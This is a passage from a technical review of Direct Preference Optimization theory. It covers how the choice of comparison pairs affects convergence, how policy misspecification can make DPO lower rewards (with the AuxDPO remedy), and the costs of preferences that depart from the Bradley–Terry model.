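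The sample size does not appear in this term, so more data cannot reduce it. The term can also be large. With B = 1, α₁ = 1, γ = β = 0.1, clean labels and an α₂ of only 0.01, it is about 1. θ already lies in a ball of that radius, so the theorem does not narrow down its location here.

This weakness of the bound does not prove that DPO fails on neural networks. The γβ term takes the remainder in the Hessian, (σ(u) − a) · ∇²u, at its largest possible size. But at the true parameters, σ(u) is the probability that a equals 1, so the remainder averages to zero over many labels. Han and colleagues use this to prove a bound for smooth nonlinear policies that vanishes with more data, under additional conditions described below.

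### Which pairs to compare

The condition number κ depends on which pairs the annotators see. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate of DPO* (2025) expresses this dependence through a comparison graph, which has a node for each response and an edge for each compared pair. It proves linear convergence for realisable preferences, using a parametrisation that lets responses share parameters as they do in a language model. The rate depends on the condition number of the matrix of prompt embeddings and on the graph's maximum degree and algebraic connectivity. The maximum degree is the largest number of comparisons involving any one response. The algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, which is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few edges connect its parts. The paper also proves that the learned reward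 differences converge to the true ones.

The tabular case shows why these quantities matter, because there the Hessian at the start of training is proportional to the Laplacian. The slowest direction of training depends on the algebraic connectivity. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and it is at most twice the maximum degree. For ten responses to one prompt, three ways of choosing pairs compare as follows:

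| Comparisons | Number of pairs | Algebraic connectivity | Largest eigenvalue | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chain, each response against the next | 9 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 40 |
| A star, one response against all others | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Every possible pair | 45 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The star needs no more labels than the chain, but its condition number is a quarter as large. In a chain, the reward gap between the two ends is the sum of nine gaps, and gradient descent converges slowly to that sum.

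Han and colleagues choose pairs to improve the final policy instead of the speed of training. Generating responses is cheap and labelling them is expensive, so they propose generating many responses and asking annotators about only the most informative pairs. They prove that DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is at most a constant times

(1/n) · trace( I · Σ_D⁻¹ ).

For log-linear policies, I is the covariance of the features under the optimal policy, which measures how strongly each direction of θ affects the model's behaviour. The matrix Σ_D is the average of β²ΔΔᵀ over the compared pairs, which measures how much information the data contain about each direction. The trace is large when a direction strongly affects the model's behaviour but the pairs rarely differ in it.

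Suppose two independent features have variances of 0.16 and 0.01 under the optimal policy, and each available pair differs by 1 in just one of them. Dividing the labels equally between them gives a trace of 0.34/β². Using 80% of the labels on the feature with the larger variance gives 0.25/β², so achieving the same bound takes 26% fewer labels.

Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains the same trace and applies to any method that learns from these comparisons. They describe the two bounds as matching, but for log-linear policies the constant in the upper bound grows with the number of features, so the bounds could differ by a factor of several thousand. The constant is the same for every choice of pairs, so the trace is still a reasonable way to rank the choices.

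Both matrices can depend on θ*, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues substitute the reference parameters θ₀ and prove that little is lost if θ* is close to θ₀. With a linear reward, the distance between them is the length of w divided by β, so the guarantee is least reliable at the small values of β that developers often use.

The method still did well in experiments. In a simulation with 12 features and 200 prompts, its shortfall was 4–44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier method for choosing pairs. Drawing pairs from the reference policy did badly, because a concentrated policy keeps producing the same few likely responses. The method also selected half of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for training Pythia 2.8B. GPT-4.1 judged the resulting model's responses better than those of the same model trained on an arbitrary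 half, at every sampling temperature tested.

### When the features move

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest treating a language model as a log-linear policy, with features from the backbone and the last layer as θ. This is correct for single-token responses. In longer responses, each token has its own softmax, and the normalisers of the two responses no longer cancel, as with ADPO. The implicit reward gap then contains a difference of log-sum-exp terms, and the loss need not be convex even if developers train only the last layer.

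Ordinary DPO training also changes the backbone, so the features change too. The smallest example is a policy with an implicit reward gap of ab, where b can be thought of as a trainable feature and a as the trainable weight on it. If 73% of annotators prefer y_w, the population loss is 0.58 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but 0.69 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The loss is therefore not convex in (a, b), because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

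The gradient at (0, 0) is zero although the loss is not at its minimum, so the PL condition fails as well. Gradient descent started there would never move. The minimiser is not unique either, because every pair of weights with ab = 1 gives the same loss.

Large networks have the same problems on a larger scale. The gradient g changes with θ, so the information in a comparison depends on the current parameters, and pairs chosen at the reference policy may become uninformative later in training. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the policy unchanged, so a minimum usually has many equivalent copies. The copies are harmless in practice, but they make a bound on the distance to a single θ* meaningless.

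Han and colleagues extend their upper bound to smooth nonlinear policies by assuming that the population loss has only one minimiser in the allowed set. They prove that the loss curves upwards in a small ball around it and that, with enough data, the minimiser of the empirical loss lies in that ball. The theorem requires the exact global minimiser, which gradient descent may not find, and a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Pythia 2.8B has about 17,000 parameters for every comparison in the full Anthropic dataset, so the guarantee does not cover their own experiment. Linearising the network around the reference model avoids these conditions by holding its features fixed, but the approximation is accurate only while the parameters stay close to those of the reference model.

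## Policies with too few parameters to express the true reward

If no setting of a network's parameters produces the true reward as its implicit reward, DPO can only approximate the true reward, even with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry preferences and a perfect optimiser. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the approximation depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Some mixtures of pairs can make the trained policy worse than the reference policy.

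### DPO as a weighted projection

For a single pair, let p be the true probability that an annotator prefers y₁, and let q be the probability that the implicit reward predicts. With unlimited data, the DPO loss on the pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p).

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the labels are. It does not depend on the policy, so minimising the total loss is the same as minimising

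Σ n(x, y₁, y₂) · KL(p ‖ q),

where the sum covers all pairs and n(x, y₁, y₂) counts how often annotators compare y₁ with y₂. This is Proposition 1 of the paper. It describes DPO as a projection, meaning a search for the nearest point in a set. The set contains every implicit reward that the policy class can express, and DPO finds the one nearest to r*. The distance depends on the errors in predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by its count.

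If the set of rewards the policy can express contains r*, up to a function of the prompt, the smallest distance is zero. The number of comparisons for each pair then makes no difference, provided that the pairs link all the responses. If r* is outside the set, changing these counts usually changes which point in the set is nearest. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its set is tiny compared with the space of all possible rewards.

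### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it chooses each response a third of the time and earns an average reward of 1.

Raising θ makes y₁ more likely relative to y₃ and y₂ less likely by the same factor. The policy therefore cannot learn that y₁ and y₂ are both better than y₃. Each pair asks for a different value of βθ:

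| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of βθ that fits the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₃ | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| y₂ and y₃ | 2 | −βθ | −2 |
| y₁ and y₂ | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |

Setting the derivative of the population loss to zero gives the compromise:

n₁₃ · (σ(βθ) − 0.731) + n₂₃ · (σ(βθ) − 0.119) + 2n₁₂ · (σ(2βθ) − 0.269) = 0.

For β = 10, the solutions are as follows. The last column is the policy's score on the RLHF objective.

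| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probability of y₂, the best response | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only y₁ and y₃ | 0.100 | 30.1% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| y₁ and y₃ ten times as often as each other pair | 0.040 | 32.0% | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.043 | 34.8% | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| Only y₁ and y₂ | −0.050 | 35.0% | 1.017 | 1.009 |
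| Only y₂ and y₃ | −0.200 | 40.2% | 1.073 | 0.941 |

When comparisons of y₁ and y₃ dominate, DPO correctly learns that y₁ is better than y₃. But the policy can express this only by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of y₂. With a ratio of ten to one, the trained policy predicts that 69% of annotators would prefer y₁ to y₂, although only 27% do.

In this example, DPO avoids the failure when annotators compare each pair equally often. It moves θ in the wrong direction only if they compare y₁ with y₃ more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, or in more than about 65% of all comparisons. If they compare only y₂ with y₃, DPO moves θ so far that the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

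The paper states the result for sufficiently large β, but this example works for any β. The loss depends on θ only through βθ, so β changes how far θ moves but not its direction. For any positive θ, the average reward is below 1. At β = 0.1, with only y₁ and y₃ in the data, the policy produces y₁ almost every time and its average reward stays just below 1. Moving θ in the other direction would have raised the average reward to nearly 2.

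IPO fails in the same way. In the paper's simulation with the ten-to-one ratio and β = 1, DPO reached θ = 0.40 and IPO reached θ = 0.10. IPO's finite targets limit how far θ moves, but the policy still cannot favour both y₁ and y₂ over y₃.

If its reward model is accurate, two-stage RLHF with the same policy class cannot reduce the average reward below that of the reference policy. Its policy must score at least as well on reward minus the KL penalty as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero.

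### Full coverage is not enough

The uniform reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely. Global coverage, which Song and colleagues prove DPO needs, therefore holds with C_glo = 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is necessary but not sufficient.

This is consistent with the positive theorem of Song and colleagues, whose bound is useful only when the implicit reward's average squared error is small. In the example, no value of θ brings that error below 0.5, even after subtracting the best constant. Coverage keeps a small error on the data from becoming large elsewhere, but a misspecified policy already has a large error on the data.

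### Two projections onto the same set

To compare DPO with RLHF for other policy classes, Gopalan and colleagues assume that β is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting parameters θ₀. The implicit reward is then approximately linear:

r̂_θ(x, y) ≈ β · ∇log π_θ₀(y | x) · (θ − θ₀).

The approximation replaces the curved set of implicit rewards with a flat one whose dimension is at most the number of components of θ. In the example, the flat set is the line through (1, −1, 0), and the approximation is exact up to a constant.

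They also simplify the RLHF objective. The average reward changes linearly with θ, with slope

g = average of r*(x, y) · ∇log π_θ₀(y | x) over responses from the reference policy.

The KL divergence is approximately ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀), where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_θ₀ (∇log π_θ₀)ᵀ. Maximising the linear term minus β times the quadratic one gives

θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ g.

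This is a natural-gradient step, which limits the change in the policy's probabilities, whereas an ordinary gradient step limits the change in the parameters. In the example, g is (1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ* is −0.5/β. At β = 10 this gives −0.05, compared with the exact optimum of −0.053.

The true reward affects this step only through g. Adding a function δ(x, y) to the reward leaves g and θ* unchanged if the average of δ(x, y) · ∇log π_θ₀(y | x) is zero. These functions form a null space. For a tabular policy, it contains only functions of the prompt, which also cancel in the original derivation of DPO. For a smaller policy class, it is much larger. In the example, δ is in the null space exactly when it gives y₁ and y₂ the same value. Adding 1.5 to both rewards has no effect on the RLHF solution because this policy cannot raise the probabilities of both y₁ and y₂ relative to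 y₃.

The true reward (1, 2, 0) is therefore the sum of two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy can express the first part, which is also the implicit reward of the RLHF solution. The second part lies in the null space, so it has no effect on RLHF. But annotators' choices between y₁ and y₃ depend on it, and fitting those choices with DPO moves θ in the wrong direction.

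Proposition 7 implies that the local RLHF solution is also a projection. Its implicit reward is the least-squares approximation to r* in the flat set, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference policy. DPO projects onto the same set, but it weights by the number of comparisons and measures error in preference probabilities.

### Drawing pairs from the reference policy

In a talk on the work, Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, argues that there is no general way to predict whether the preference data will lead to a good outcome. This is too pessimistic for developers who can choose which responses to compare. If both responses come from the reference policy, the gradient of the DPO loss at the start of training is

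−β · average of (σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)) − ½) · (∇log π_θ₀(y₁ | x) − ∇log π_θ₀(y₂ | x)).

For small gaps z, σ(z) − ½ is about z/4. The gradient is then proportional to −g, so a gradient descent step on the DPO loss moves the policy in the direction that raises the true average reward. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, prove a more general version. Their sampler mixes pairs from the current policy with pairs from two altered versions of it, one that favours responses with high implicit rewards more and one that favours them less. With this sampler, the gradient of the DPO loss points along the gradient of the RLHF objective, apart from a second-order error. At the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero, so the three versions are identical and every pair comes from the reference policy.

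The three-response counterexample does not fit pairs drawn from the reference policy. Independent draws from a uniform policy produce each pair equally often, and DPO succeeds when the counts are equal. Gopalan and colleagues say in their problem setup that pairs come from the reference policy, but they treat the counts as fixed numbers, so they can choose a ratio of ten to one. Such imbalances are still realistic, since many public datasets contain responses written by other models.

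Equal counts can lead DPO to lower the average reward. Suppose the reference policy has θ₀ = 2 instead, so that it chooses y₁ 87% of the time, y₂ 2% and y₃ 12%. With equal counts and β = 10, DPO lowers θ to 1.957 and the average reward falls from 0.899 to 0.896. RLHF would raise θ to 2.046. If the pairs come from the reference policy, DPO raises θ to 2.043, close to the RLHF value. Matching the counts to the reference policy doesn't require knowing r*.

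The approximation σ(z) − ½ ≈ z/4 becomes poor when rewards are far apart. In one example, the reference policy is uniform over three responses with rewards 6, 1 and 0, and the trained policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−5θ) and e^(4θ). A small increase in θ from 0 raises the average reward, but DPO lowers θ, even with equal counts, because σ(z) − ½ is only about twice as large for a gap of 6 as for a gap of 1. Drawing pairs from the reference policy is therefore a good rule when preferences are moderate, but it does not guarantee that DPO will raise the average reward.

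### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues keep the data as they are and change the loss. Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response an auxiliary offset δ(x, y) and trains it together with θ. The offsets must lie in the null space, so that they can absorb only the part of the reward that RLHF would ignore. The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( r̂_θ(x, y_w) + δ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) − δ(x, y_l) ).

In the three-response example, let c be the offset that y₁ and y₂ share, minus the offset of y₃. The three reward gaps then give the equations

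- βθ + c = 1
- −βθ + c = 2
- 2βθ = −1

All three equations hold when βθ = −0.5 and c = 1.5. The fit is perfect, so the counts no longer affect the solution, and θ equals the local RLHF solution. The data must still link the three responses. If annotators compare only y₁ and y₃, only the first equation remains, and every θ satisfies it with a suitable c.

For a general policy class, the flat set and the null space together span all possible rewards, so the augmented model is never misspecified in the linear approximation. According to Proposition 9, the θ that minimises the AuxDPO loss equals θ* up to a small error when β is large. As worded, this guarantees very little, because a large β keeps every solution close to θ₀, so ordinary DPO and the untrained reference policy are also close to θ*. A useful guarantee would bound the error in β(θ − θ₀). The example is consistent with such a bound,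 since β(θ* − θ₀) is −0.526 at β = 10 and approaches AuxDPO's −0.5 as β grows.

With finite data, AuxDPO trains two offsets for each comparison and replaces the exact constraint with a penalty,

λ · ‖ average of δ(x, y) · ∇log π_θ₀(y | x) ‖²,

where the average covers the responses in the data. The offsets are used only in training, so the final model is an ordinary language model of the same size.

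### Results on language models

The researchers compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that adds a penalty to keep preferred responses likely, on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and RewardBench 2, which has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. In the in-domain setting, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the out-of-domain setting, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with about 340,000 pairs.

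For Llama-3.1-8B they measured how often the model's own answers to MMLU-Pro questions were correct:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

Out of domain, DPO made the model less accurate than the base model in five of the ten subjects the paper lists, while AuxDPO improved accuracy in all ten. In law, for example, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.25% to 23.61%.

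They also measured how often each model gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and setting. The largest differences were out of domain on RewardBench 2, where DPO lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 8.16% relative to the base model and AuxDPO raised it by 18.36%. IPO beat AuxDPO in one case, Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro out of domain.

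### How large β has to be

The local analysis needs a large β because the error of the linear approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/β. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a threshold for β exists, but they do not estimate it for any network or report the β used in their language-model runs. AuxDPO extends a trainer from a widely used software library, and the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives a default β of 0.1. If their runs used this default, the bound on the error is 100 times as large as at β = 10.

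The three-response example shows what can happen outside the large-β regime:

| β | θ under AuxDPO | θ under exact RLHF | Reward under AuxDPO | Reward under exact RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.050 | −0.053 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −20 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

The paper's own simulation matches the row for β = 1, where AuxDPO moves only half as far as RLHF. AuxDPO reproduces the natural-gradient step, which is no longer the RLHF optimum. At β = 0.1 the parameters differ by a factor of four, but both policies produce y₂ nearly every time, so the difference in reward is small. AuxDPO moves in the right direction in all three rows. But in a real network, the gradients that define the null space also change as the policy moves, so a null space computed at the reference policy may not stay correct.

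### Whether misspecification explains the benchmark scores

The number of parameters is a bigger difficulty for this explanation than the size of β. Llama-3.1-8B has 8.03 billion trainable parameters, and the UltraFeedback pairs contain about 680,000 responses, or almost 12,000 parameters per response, so the gradients ∇log π_θ₀(y | x) of different responses will probably be linearly independent. In that case the linearised policy can fit any set of reward gaps on the training pairs, and there is no misspecification there. The constraint then allows only zero offsets, and AuxDPO with an exact constraint would be the same as DPO.

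The implementation applies the constraint to one small batch at a time, where independence is even more likely. It needs an added term that rewards large offsets to keep them from shrinking to zero, and it caps each offset at 1 in absolute value. The offsets in the full fine-tuning runs therefore probably do not lie in the null space that the theory describes.

The offsets could still help by acting as a regulariser. Raising the preferred response's offset and lowering the rejected response's offset reduces the loss on a pair. In the loss above, offsets of 1 and −1 add 2 to the gap, which reduces the pair's initial weight in the gradient of θ from 0.5 to 0.12, so the policy changes less in response to each label. Smaller updates could explain why AuxDPO gained most out of domain, where overfitting to the training data does the most harm. IPO and DPOP also beat DPO on the MMLU-Pro answers,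 by about five points out of domain, although neither corrects misspecification.

A model with enough parameters can still be misspecified in other ways. The true reward is defined for every prompt and response, and a policy that fits its training pairs may be unable to fit all the rest. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the derivation of DPO fails under any constraint on the policy, including early stopping and weight decay. The AuxDPO runs, for example, used a single pass over the data, which restricts training to policies it can reach in a limited number of gradient steps. But AuxDPO's null space depends on the network's gradients at the reference policy, so it does not describe the limits that a short training run imposes.

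Gopalan and colleagues came closest to testing the cause by varying the number of trainable parameters. They trained between a quarter and all of the transformer blocks, and in some runs only the last block or a small low-rank adapter inside it, with 20 random seeds per setting. Accuracy generally improved with more trainable parameters, and AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the most restricted settings. This fits the theory, which predicts that AuxDPO should help most when the policy class is small. But AuxDPO also outperformed DPO when all parameters were trainable, where misspecification on the training pairs is least likely. A comparison with offsets of the same size but no null-space constraint would show whether the advantage comes from correcting misspecification or simply from adding offsets, but they do not report one.

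## ReLU networks, and preferences that no score can represent

A large enough network would remove the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues describe. Wills and colleagues analyse misspecification that arises when human preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that remains however large the network is. They also calculate how quickly the remaining errors shrink for ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, t) for an input t.

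### Why score differences sum to zero

DPO predicts choices from differences in implicit reward, which is a single score s(y) for each response. Around any three responses to the same prompt, these differences cancel:

(s(y₁) − s(y₂)) + (s(y₂) − s(y₃)) + (s(y₃) − s(y₁)) = 0.

Real preferences need not obey this rule. Let f*(y₁, y₂) = log( p/(1 − p) ) be the true log-odds, where p is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂. The curl of three responses is

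f*(y₁, y₂) + f*(y₂, y₃) + f*(y₃, y₁).

No score can reproduce all three preferences if the curl is not zero, but a suitable score exists if the curl is zero for every three responses. For any fixed response y₀, s(y) = f*(y, y₀) is such a score, because the zero curl of y, y′ and y₀ gives f*(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′).

The triangle-curl I(f*) is the average squared curl over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the data distribution. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their theory requires finite log-odds, so it excludes unanimous preferences.

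Preferences can have a curl without running in a circle. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, so the curl is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85. The Bradley–Terry model would require log-odds of 1.69 for the last pair, or a preference of about 84.5%. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the DPO loss is lowest at this compromise:

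| Pair | True preference | Implicit reward gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 70% | 0.58 | 64% |
| 2 over 3 | 70% | 0.58 | 64% |
| 1 over 3 | 70% | 1.15 | 76% |

### Consistent people, inconsistent averages

A curl can appear in pooled preferences even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show that when users each follow the model with their own rewards, a single reward may not fit their pooled choices.

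Suppose response A is accurate and polite, B is only polite, and C is neither. Half of the annotators care only about accuracy and give A, B and C rewards of 3, 0 and 0. The other half care only about politeness and give rewards of 3, 3 and 0. As a group, the annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates imply that the third should be 88%.

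Pooling can also create a cycle. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes three people whose preferences, when averaged, favor y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁, each with probability 2/3. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate that the log-odds around such a cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. If the pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same implicit reward. A tabular DPO policy would then keep their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy, even though two thirds of the labels for each pair favor the same response.

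### What the curl costs

The excess loss is the population loss minus the lowest value that any function of the prompt and both responses could reach. Let s*(x, y) be the average log-odds in favour of y against a random response, and write Δ_s for the difference between two scores. For any class S of scores, Wills and colleagues prove that the smallest excess loss within the class is at most

⅛ · min over s in S of the average of (Δ_s − Δ_s*)² + I(f*)/24.

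The first term measures how well the class can approximate s*, and a larger network can reduce this term. The second term depends only on people's preferences and on which responses are compared in the data.

The constant 1/24 is the product of 1/3 and 1/8. Among all score differences, Δ_s* is the closest to f* in mean squared error, with an error of I(f*)/3. The curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4, so a squared error of e² in the log-odds raises the loss by at most e²/8.

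In the 70% example, the three responses are equally likely, so three independent draws are all different 2/9 of the time. The curl is zero in all other cases. The triangle-curl is therefore 0.16, and the curl term is 0.0066. The actual minimum excess loss is 0.0056, less than 1% of the loss of 0.693 at the start of training.

The lower bound is δ² · I(f*)/6. It holds if every true preference, and every preference that a score in the class predicts, lies between δ and 1 − δ. The bound is weak for realistic scores. If scores can range from −5 to 5, δ must be below 0.000045, and the upper bound's curl term is then over 100 million times the lower bound. Part of this gap is avoidable, because the proof replaces δ(1 − δ) with the smaller δ². Keeping δ(1 − δ) would make the lower bound about 22,000 times larger.

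A small loss can still change which response comes first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers annotators who notice some differences between responses more easily than others. In one example, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Each majority agrees with the correct ranking of A first, B second and C last. But with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C by a larger margin. Starting from a uniform reference policy with β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy would produce B about 3.4 times as often as A. Two-stage RLHF has the same problem because its reward model fits the same differences.

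Gölz and colleagues measure harm to users with a quantity called distortion. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy can achieve to the average utility of the learned policy. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying them by a constant k gives Bradley–Terry rewards. With unlimited data, DPO's distortion can grow exponentially in k.

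The alternative they recommend, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps distortion to about k/2. It first fits a model that takes both responses as input, which lets it represent a curl. It then looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time.

The exponential result for DPO requires comparisons drawn from a distribution very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two match.

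### How fast a ReLU network approximates the score

To show that the approximation term can vanish, Wills and colleagues use a ReLU network that takes the prompt and response together as a vector of d numbers and outputs one score. They assume that each number lies in a fixed range, and that s* is bounded and Hölder continuous:

|s*(z) − s*(z′)| ≤ B · ‖z − z′‖^α, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Here ‖z − z′‖ is the largest difference in any coordinate. An α of 1 means that the score changes at most in proportion to the change in the input, while a smaller α allows sharper local changes. For a network whose depth is roughly proportional to L₀ and whose width is proportional to N₀, the smallest excess loss is at most

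C · (L₀N₀)^(−4α/d) + I(f*)/24.

The constant C depends on d, α, B and the range of the inputs. As the network grows, the first term goes to zero and the second does not change. The same bound holds if the network clips its scores between −B and B.

The rate is extremely slow in high dimensions. With α = 1, halving the first term means multiplying L₀N₀ by 2^(d/4), which is 2 when d is 4 but about 34 million when d is 100. If the vector contained just one number per token, a prompt and response totaling 500 tokens would give d = 500 and require a factor of about 10^37.

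Smoothness is also a strange assumption for such a vector, because tokens with neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary can have unrelated meanings. The theorem shows that a large enough network exists, but its rate gives no useful estimate of how large a language model must be.

Dong and colleagues seem to disagree that extra capacity is harmless. They divide the excess loss into an embedding loss, which comes from giving different responses the same representation, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no score can fit. A richer representation lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more preference cycles. In their experiments, the excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate representation dimension.

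However, if each richer representation keeps all the information in the simpler one, the total cannot rise at the best population fit, because any reward that uses the simpler representation is still available. An intermediate optimum must then come from something else, such as limited data or imperfect fitting.

### The bound for finite data

With n comparisons, the clipped network that minimises the empirical loss has, with probability at least 1 − q, an excess loss of at most

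C · (L₀N₀)^(−4α/d) + I(f*)/24 + 8R_n + 2M · √( log(2/q) / (2n) ),

where M = log(1 + e^(2B)). The bound has three parts: the approximation error of the network, the curl, and the estimation error in the last two terms. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the network's scores can match random plus and minus signs on n inputs.

With B = 2, n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.035, about five times the curl term in the 70% example. The two terms would be equal at about 2.7 million comparisons.

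The R_n term is a bigger problem for large networks. A network flexible enough to match every pattern of signs has R_n = B, so 8R_n is 16 when B is 2, which makes the bound useless. Wills and colleagues do not specify how depth and width should grow with n to prevent this. They also assume exact minimisation. If training stops short of the minimum, the remaining gap in the empirical loss adds to the bound, and the theorem includes no estimate of that gap under gradient descent.

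### Contextual preference accuracy

To connect the loss to the policy's behaviour, Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy (CPA). For a randomly chosen comparison, it is the probability that training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's:

π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x) > π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x).

An unchanged ratio counts as half. The maximum is the average share of annotators in the majority, so it is below 100% whenever annotators disagree. The shortfall from this maximum is at most √(2 × excess loss).

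This inequality can be loose. In the 70% example it allows a shortfall of 11 percentage points, but the fitted policy ranks every pair correctly and has no shortfall. In Xing's example, the reversed pair lowers CPA from 69% to 63%.

CPA does not measure how much a ratio changes, so a policy that has barely moved from the reference policy can reach the maximum CPA. High CPA also does not mean the policy gives preferred responses higher probabilities than rejected ones, which Chen and colleagues measured as ranking accuracy. Both responses in a pair may even become less likely. Wills and colleagues therefore do not treat CPA as a measure of the quality of generated responses.

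### The distance to a transformer

The ReLU network scores responses but does not generate them. Its policy comes from using that score as the reward in the closed form, which reweights the reference policy and normalises over all possible responses. Generating a response would require a way to sample from that distribution, whereas a transformer outputs normalised probabilities one token at a time. The hardness results of Lin and colleagues imply that a small network may be able to score finished responses even when no reasonably sized transformer can represent the corresponding policy.

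The approximation rate and the finite-sample theorem are closer to results about reward models than to results about DPO, because the network has the same form as a reward model and minimises the same loss. Neither theorem shows that a transformer trained with DPO can achieve the same error.

The curl result applies to transformers. A transformer's implicit reward is one number for each response, regardless of how the model computes its probabilities, so the reward differences around a cycle of any three responses sum to zero. More layers, parameters or training data cannot change this. The numerical lower bound also applies if the predicted and true preferences stay within the range it assumes. IPO compares two scores in the same way, so it cannot represent arbitrary preferences either.

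### How far human preferences depart from Bradley–Terry

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) relates the Bradley–Terry model to how developers collect data. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, the model holds, with a reward equal to the log ratio of their distributions. The paper suggests that strong dependence, as when someone edits a rejected response to create the preferred one, is a sign of misspecification.

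This sign is unreliable because labeling one of two sampled responses as better makes the preferred and rejected responses dependent, even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The theorem guarantees only that some independent distribution has the same preference probabilities.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks on artificial preferences. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when it did not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the higher error came mainly from preferences that no score could match.

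Evidence from people comes mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Xing found cyclic patterns in its votes beyond what sampling noise would produce. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes and found that users favour one of two related models more strongly than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for versions of one model and 1.26 times as large for different sizes. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

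That difference corresponds to a curl of about 0.19. If every set of three responses had a curl of this size, the curl term in the bound would be 0.0015. But Arena scores a model across many prompts, while DPO scores a response to one prompt, and averaging over prompts could create a curl that no single prompt has.

Bakshi and colleagues used 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, a setting closer to DPO's. Preferences between two summaries from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as those between a human summary and a model's. In the training portion alone, the factor was 1.02, with an interval that included 1, and they call the test inconclusive.

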